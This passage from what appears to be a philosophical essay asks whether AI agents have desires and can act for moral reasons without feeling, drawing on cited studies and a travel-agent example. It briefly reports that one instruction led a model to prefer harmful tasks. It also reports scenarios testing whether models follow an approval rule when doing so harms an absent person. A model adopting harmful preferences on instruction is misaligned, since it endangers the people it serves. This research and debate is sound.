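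Engineers could deliberately build a state that steers an agent's actions. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, propose that an agent's motivation should exist as a structure its designers can inspect, "not only as text the system can generate about itself". Their agent would track needs such as competence and reducing uncertainty, and would select an action before producing any words. They use "feelings" for labels that summarise the agent's needs and its current style of processing. An artificial travel agent built this way might have a variable labelled "concern" that rose as the travel budget ran out. An engineer could use the label to help predict the agent's bookings, but could not tell from it whether the agent was worried.

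### Whether a steering state is a desire

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that language models want anything. A model calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers, but the three researchers argue that this "merely adjusts statistical tendencies". The model comes to behave as if it had preferences, without acquiring anything like a desire or a purpose. By contrast, emotions and needs shape people's judgements, and people can lose friends or a living through their mistakes.

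This is a good reason not to rely on a model's statements about what it wants. The reversal Gilg and colleagues produced with one instruction also gives this reason some support, since people do not usually come to prefer harmful tasks because someone has asked them to play a part.

But we can't tell what training has produced from a description of how it works. Human learning changes the connections between brain cells, and we don't conclude from this that it creates no desires. Gilg and colleagues found an internal state that ranks tasks, and altering it changed what the model chose. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could accept that finding and still deny that the state is a desire, but they would then need an account of desire that excludes it.

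Many philosophers' accounts of desire do not require feeling. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines a desire as a representation of a state of affairs to be achieved, or a ranking of such states, and finds good reason to attribute desires to many AI systems. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of theories allow language agents to have beliefs and desires, though theories that tie desire closely to human psychology may not. Patrick Butlin has argued that systems trained by reward can be agents in a minimal sense, and he thinks those that use a model of their surroundings to look ahead may act for reasons.

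Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give much weight to whether a model has robust dispositions to act. The evidence is mixed. The grid-world model fetched a key when it needed one, but it also often moved towards a key when it didn't. The choices of several models that Wang and colleagues tested also depended heavily on which option came first. An AI travel agent that kept to its budget only when the cheap hotel was listed first would have at most a weak desire to save money.

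On Smithies's theory, even a perfectly robust agent would want nothing if it could not feel. But he accepts that belief alone can move someone, so he could still allow that a goal guides the agent's actions.

If such an agent feels nothing and really acts, premise 2 is false as a claim about agents in general. Dewey could reply that the behaviour of his "reasoning automaton" is not conduct. He would then be conceding that an end can steer behaviour without feeling, but this would not affect his claim about human beings.

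### Moral reasons without feeling

In a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that a machine could not act for the right reasons even if its decisions were indistinguishable from a good person's. They thought that acting for a reason requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that machines lack. Anyone who attributes desires on the basis of how a system functions will reject the claim that machines lack them, but a machine that has desires may still act for the wrong reasons.

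Some of Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios test this with a written rule that requires approval before acting, when following the rule would harm somebody who is not present. Reasoning about the stakes moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B towards following the rule anyway. It moved Meta's Llama model towards contacting the person who could give approval, though the effect was about a seventh as large as in the main scenarios.

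Suppose the travel budget exists to protect a fund for employees in difficulty, and a storm strands one of them overnight. An agent that understood the point of the limit would at least ask whether it could pay for another room. An agent that let the employee sleep in the station to save the fund £90 would keep to the budget but ignore the reason for it. On Arpaly's view, an act deserves moral praise only when the agent responds to what makes it right, and these two models seem to have responded to the rule instead. Researchers can test whether a model responds to the reason for a rule without knowing whether it feels anything.

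Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that a being that cannot feel cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons or be accountable for what it does. In her view, nobody can understand what it is to hurt someone without having felt pain, and for an algorithm that feels nothing, values are at most items on a list with numbers attached.

Véliz is probably right that someone who has never felt pain doesn't know what pain is like. But a person may not need to know this to be moved by the fact that others suffer from it. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no pain, can presumably understand that burning someone is wrong, and refrain for the victim's sake. She still has affection and joy to draw on, however, so her case shows only that an agent can be moved in this way without having felt pain. Véliz and Chalmers would disagree about whether Chalmers's Vulcans, who have no feelings at all,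 could value anything. An artificial agent that passed every test of whether its stated goals guide its actions would not settle that disagreement.
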